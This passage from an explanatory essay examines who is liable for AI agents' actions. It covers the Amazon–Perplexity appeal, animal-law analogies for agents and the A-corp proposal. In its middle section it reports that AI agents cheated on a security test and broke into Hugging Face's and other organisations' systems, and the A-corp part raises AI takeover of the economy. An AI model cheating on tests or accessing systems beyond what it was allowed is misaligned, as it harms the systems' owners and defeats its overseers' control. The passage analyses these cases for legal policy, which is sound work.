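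The judges' reasoning therefore rested partly on the phrase about a tool and partly on the route the data took. Perplexity had compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in an address at the checkout, while Amazon pointed out that Perplexity had also likened it to an efficient human shopper. The judges didn't choose between these comparisons, but distinguished the case from an earlier one in which a company's own systems had caused messages to appear on Facebook without passing through a user's computer first.

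This is a sensible way to decide who has accessed a computer, but a poor way to decide who should pay for an agent's mistakes. If Perplexity ran the same Assistant on its own servers, the company might be the one accessing Amazon, even though the Assistant would still buy the same products for the same people. The invoice firm's agent may have to log in to suppliers' websites, but whether it runs in the office or in the developer's data centre has little to do with who was careless.

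The judges limited their decision, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions in other ways, such as for negligence or another tort. They also left open whether a developer that had more control over its agent, or whose servers contacted a website directly, would be accessing that website. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, they decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. The case continues in the lower court (ZwillGen, 2026, *Web Scraping Digest*).

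Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger panel of the court's judges. *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction* (Mealey's, 2026) reports Amazon's complaint that the first panel had reviewed the injunction by the wrong standard, in an area with little other case law. The court refused the request on 10 September, according to *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026), so the August decision stands.

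The decision is less reassuring for users than for Perplexity, because if the user is the one who accesses Amazon, Amazon can ask whether the user had permission. But SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains that where the statute was unclear, the judges decided against liability, partly because Amazon's theory might have exposed users to prosecution for helping Perplexity get in. A customer who logs in with their own password is also probably authorised to be there, and *Van Buren* held that using permitted access for an improper purpose isn't enough to break the hacking law.

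A claim for breach of contract remains possible, because the judges said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The law firm Ropes & Gray cites the case of hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the hacking law in 2022, but a lower court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. Amazon is more likely to close a shopper's account than to sue the shopper, but a business whose agent uses a supplier's website every day should have someone read the terms.

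### An agent that nobody sent

The Assistant was acting for a user who wanted something from Amazon, but other agents have broken into systems without any such user. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents tried to cheat on a security test, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This surprised the people who had made the agents. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) adds that Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and finds that nobody is quite sure who is liable.

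Liability is least certain under the hacking law. If an agent is only a tool, OpenAI was presumably the person accessing Hugging Face, because it was using the tool. But the law requires intentional access, and OpenAI apparently didn't intend any. The agents acted as if they intended it, but they aren't legal persons. A court might therefore conclude that nobody committed the break-in.

Ayres and Balkin would avoid this result by presuming that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, and then asking whether the people behind it had acted reasonably. Hugging Face could make a similar argument in an ordinary negligence claim. It would have to show that OpenAI hadn't taken enough care to contain agents it was testing for their ability to attack computers, but it wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant to break in. The defendant would be easy to identify,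 because OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the principal.

Even this might fail if OpenAI had taken every precaution that seemed reasonable at the time. American courts face a similar problem with blasting, and they generally make the person who sets off the explosives pay for the damage, however careful they were. There is a good case for treating tests of this kind the same way, because the company chooses to run a dangerous test and learns from it, while the other company may not even know the test is taking place.

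### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, propose sorting agents by how dangerous each one is and whether somebody can control it and answer for it. Their model is medieval English law, which treated owned dogs differently from wild animals. The table combines examples from Farrar and from Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, an interview with Weinstock.

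| | Somebody answers for it | Nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| **Less dangerous** | Pomeranian: the owner pays for the harm. Air Canada's chatbot is one. | Fox: people mostly put up with it. An example is an open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed. |
| **More dangerous** | Pit bull: the owner pays and has to follow stricter rules. An example is a system that ranks emergency patients. | Wolf: medieval people tried to get rid of them. An example is an agent that empties strangers' cryptocurrency wallets and has no known owner. |

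One advantage of the scheme is that an owner can move an agent from one box to another. Weinstock says access to money makes an agent much more dangerous, so the invoice agent is closer to a pit bull when it can pay €40,000 than when it can pay €750. Websites can also treat agents differently depending on their box. A bank might refuse any agent without the equivalent of a collar that names its owner, and a shop might let unknown agents browse but not buy.

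The second question combines two: whether anyone can control an agent and whether anyone can find its owner. Weinstock's example of a fox seems to match the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, but its operator eventually came forward, so the agent did have an owner, who was at first unknown. Farrar describes the Hugging Face break-in as one version of the wolf scenario, although everybody knew whose agents were involved. A register might have helped Shambaugh, but it would not have helped Hugging Face, where the problem was containing the agents.

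Comparing agents to dogs also doesn't settle how strict the law should be. In some places a dog's owner pays for every bite, while in others the owner pays only if they knew the dog was dangerous or were careless. If the invoice firm's agent has never accused an honest supplier before, the supplier gets its €15,000 under the first rule but perhaps not under the second.

True wolves may still be rare, but Weinstock expects arrangements in which thousands of agents instruct one another and nobody can trace their actions to a person. He also compares agents that keep running after their owners forget them to stray dogs. Even a forgotten agent runs on somebody's computer, though. The company that rents out the computer can switch the agent off, and lawmakers could require it to do so after a complaint. That wouldn't compensate anyone for harm already done, so victims would still need a fund or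 insurance.

### Giving the agent its own money

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" that would have to compensate for any damage they caused. The Commission has never proposed such a law, and the new product liability rules instead treat an AI system as a product with a manufacturer.

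Arbel and colleagues have a more detailed proposal, the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Like any company, it could own property, sign contracts and defend itself in court. AI systems would run it, but identifiable humans would have to own it. The owner would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and a payment or contract would count as the A-corp's only if it carried that certificate. The manager could pass on narrower permissions to other AI systems. If the A-corp harmed somebody, it would pay from its own assets.

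Human ownership provides thin identification. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identification to follow from the money:

1. AI systems need resources to achieve their goals, above all computing power, and they would hold these resources through A-corps.
2. An AI manager that let others misuse the A-corp's resources would be less able to achieve its goals.
3. So it would share control only with AI systems that had the same goals, and would keep checking on them.
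4. A-corps that did this badly would run out of money and disappear.
5. The A-corps that survived would have coherent goals, and would avoid harming people when the damages would cost them more than they gained.

Owners might use A-corps as empty shells. For example, someone could set one up to pay invoices for other companies, leave €5,000 in it and take out the profits every month. If it then sent €40,000 of a client's money to someone who forged an invoice, the client would get back €5,000 at most, and the owner would keep the earlier profits.

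An A-corp with little to lose would also have a reason to take risks. Suppose it could skip a security check, with a 90 per cent chance of gaining €1,000 and a 10 per cent chance of causing €100,000 of damage to others. On average, this gains €900 and does €10,000 of harm, so nobody should do it. But an A-corp with only €5,000 can't lose more than that, so its average loss is €500 and it ends up €400 better off on average. Any A-corp with less than €9,000 would also gain on average by skipping the check, so the fifth step of the argument fails for it.

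Defenders of the idea reply that people already set up empty companies, and courts sometimes make the owners pay when they have abused the arrangement. Arbel and colleagues would allow owners to be held responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Lawmakers could also require every A-corp to hold a minimum amount of money or buy insurance. An insurer that knew about the skipped check would charge at least €10,000 to cover it, so the A-corp would gain nothing by skipping it.

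These replies help, but mostly by bringing people and their money back in. Insurance works just as well without an A-corp, since lawmakers could require anyone who uses a high-risk agent to insure it. The A-corp adds the hope that AI systems would protect its assets for their own reasons. Systems with lasting goals may one day do that. But the invoice agent has a list of bills to pay, and nothing suggests that it would care if the company went bankrupt.

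Critics also object that A-corps treat software too much like people. Arbel and colleagues reply that their reasons are practical and don't depend on whether AI systems are conscious. They also discuss the more serious objection that AI systems might gradually take over the economy through A-corps. Human owners would still receive the profits, which is some protection, but AI systems would decide what a growing share of the world's money was used for.

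Weinstock is open to some form of incorporation too, because it might bring ownerless agents under the law. The A-corp wouldn't do this by itself, since an agent without a human owner couldn't register one. It suits known owners who can't supervise everything their agents do. The invoice firm already has an owner and a bank account, and its suppliers know where to find it. If it moved its agent into a separate company with only €5,000, the suppliers would have good reason to ask for payment in advance, because the new company might not be able to cover what it owed them.
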